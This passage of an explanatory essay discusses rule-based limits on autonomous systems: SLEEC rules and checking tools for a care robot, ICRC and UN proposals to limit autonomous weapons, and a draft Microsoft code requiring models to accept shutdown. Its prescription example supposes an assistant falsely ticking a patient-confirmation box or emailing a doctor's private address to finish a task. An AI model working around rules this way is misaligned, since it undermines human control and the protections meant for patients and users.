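Calinescu and colleagues limited the ban on calling to cases where the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer. They also cut the ban from four minutes to one, which leaves time to call after a smoke alarm. The first change is clearly right, but the second is broader than necessary, because after one minute the robot may call against the man's wishes even if nothing is burning. An extra exception for smoke would have resolved the conflict and kept his refusal in force for the full four minutes. They already give the smoke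 alarm priority while the robot is running, so they hardly need the shorter ban.

Another tool compares a robot's design with its rules. In one design, the robot kept fetching ingredients for a while after the man fell before asking for his consent. It took every action the rule required, but called for help after five minutes instead of four. Calinescu and colleagues count cancelling the robot as a good outcome if a team cannot find rules that everyone accepts or cannot build the abilities those rules require. The Delft group wanted its moral ODD to allow the same conclusion.

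Newer work tries to make the checks easier to use. The solver's output can be hard to read, so Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, have a language model explain each inconsistency in plain words. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a better interface for Feng and colleagues' tool, which four people from different professions tried. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) instead enforces SLEEC rules while the system runs. This helps if the robot's planner chooses a forbidden action, but not if the camera misidentifies a nightgown as a dress, because the enforcement software depends on the same measurement.

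### Limits on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. The limits states have discussed for such weapons look much more like an ODD than like the curtain rule. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. For the rest, it proposed limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It also proposed using them only where there are no civilians, and only under the supervision of people who can step in and switch them off.

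In 2023 a group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a similar list. It agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. That November the convention's members asked the group to work out elements of an international instrument by consensus and report to a review conference in 2026. Each state is left with much of the decision about when limits are necessary, and any state can block stricter wording because the group works by consensus.

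A commander might send out a drone that is allowed to attack only air-defense radars, inside a square of 10 by 10 km, for 20 minutes, with one strike. All four limits are easy to write down and program, but the area and duration limits depend on each other. A bus traveling at 60 km/h covers 20 km in 20 minutes, so it could be well outside the square at launch and next to the radar when the drone strikes. If the mission lasted three minutes, the bus could cover only 3 km, and a commander who had surveyed the square and a 3 km strip around it would know about any such bus that could reach the radar before the strike. A shorter mission therefore makes the commander's survey more likely to stay accurate throughout the mission.

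Some argue that limits fixed in advance can secure responsibility, because if the limits are tight enough, the commander can foresee what the weapon will do and can answer for it. In 2015 two Dutch government advisory bodies took roughly this view. They thought that people can exercise meaningful control by choosing the target, the weapon, and the time and place of an attack, even if nobody can stop the weapon after launch. An artillery crew is likewise held responsible for a shell it cannot call back.

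Opponents reply that the law of war requires judgment during the attack. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets, and its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that the law requires a human being to make such decisions. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions supports his argument to some extent, because it requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

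The bus could stop beside the radar in the tenth minute. A camera might detect it, and a programmer could write a rule to abort the strike if a bus is within 200 m. It is harder to write a rule for the military advantage that must be weighed against harm to civilians. If the air raid that the strike was meant to protect is called off, destroying the radar may bring hardly any advantage, but the radar will look the same. The drone's sensors can't detect this change, so someone would have to stay in contact with the drone and call it back.

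The two arguments are partly about different questions. Tight limits can settle who is responsible for an attack without making the attack lawful. They work best where little judgment is still needed, for example against a warship far from civilian shipping. In a town, a person needs to watch and be able to intervene, as the Red Cross proposed.

Limits by target type do not work when the targets are people. A soldier becomes protected the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, though he may be wearing the same uniform in the same place. A weapon would have to interpret what he is doing, perhaps from a raised hand or a dropped rifle. This is a strong reason for the separate ban on weapons that target people.

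### A code of conduct in ordinary language

An AI assistant that handles email, bookings and software encounters too many kinds of situation for anyone to list the events and measures in advance. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, written in ordinary language. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

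Suppose a man asks an assistant to renew his mother's prescription, and the clinic's website requires the user to confirm that he is the patient. Ticking the box would finish the task but work around a rule, so the assistant should stop and tell him. German law similarly requires a driverless car to stop at a solid line and ask its supervisor. The case is harder if the website is down and the assistant finds the doctor's private email address, because writing to the doctor could count as a workaround or as ordinary initiative. It is also unclear whose control comes first if the mother has told the clinic not to deal with her son.

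Whoever writes a SLEEC rule would have to settle these points beforehand. With Microsoft's code, the model has to interpret the text when a case comes up, so the code can cover situations that nobody foresaw. However, no solver can search the text for conflicts, and two versions of a model may interpret the same sentence differently. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Testers could prepare for that by writing the prescription case as a scenario now, with "stops and tells the user" as the pass criterion.
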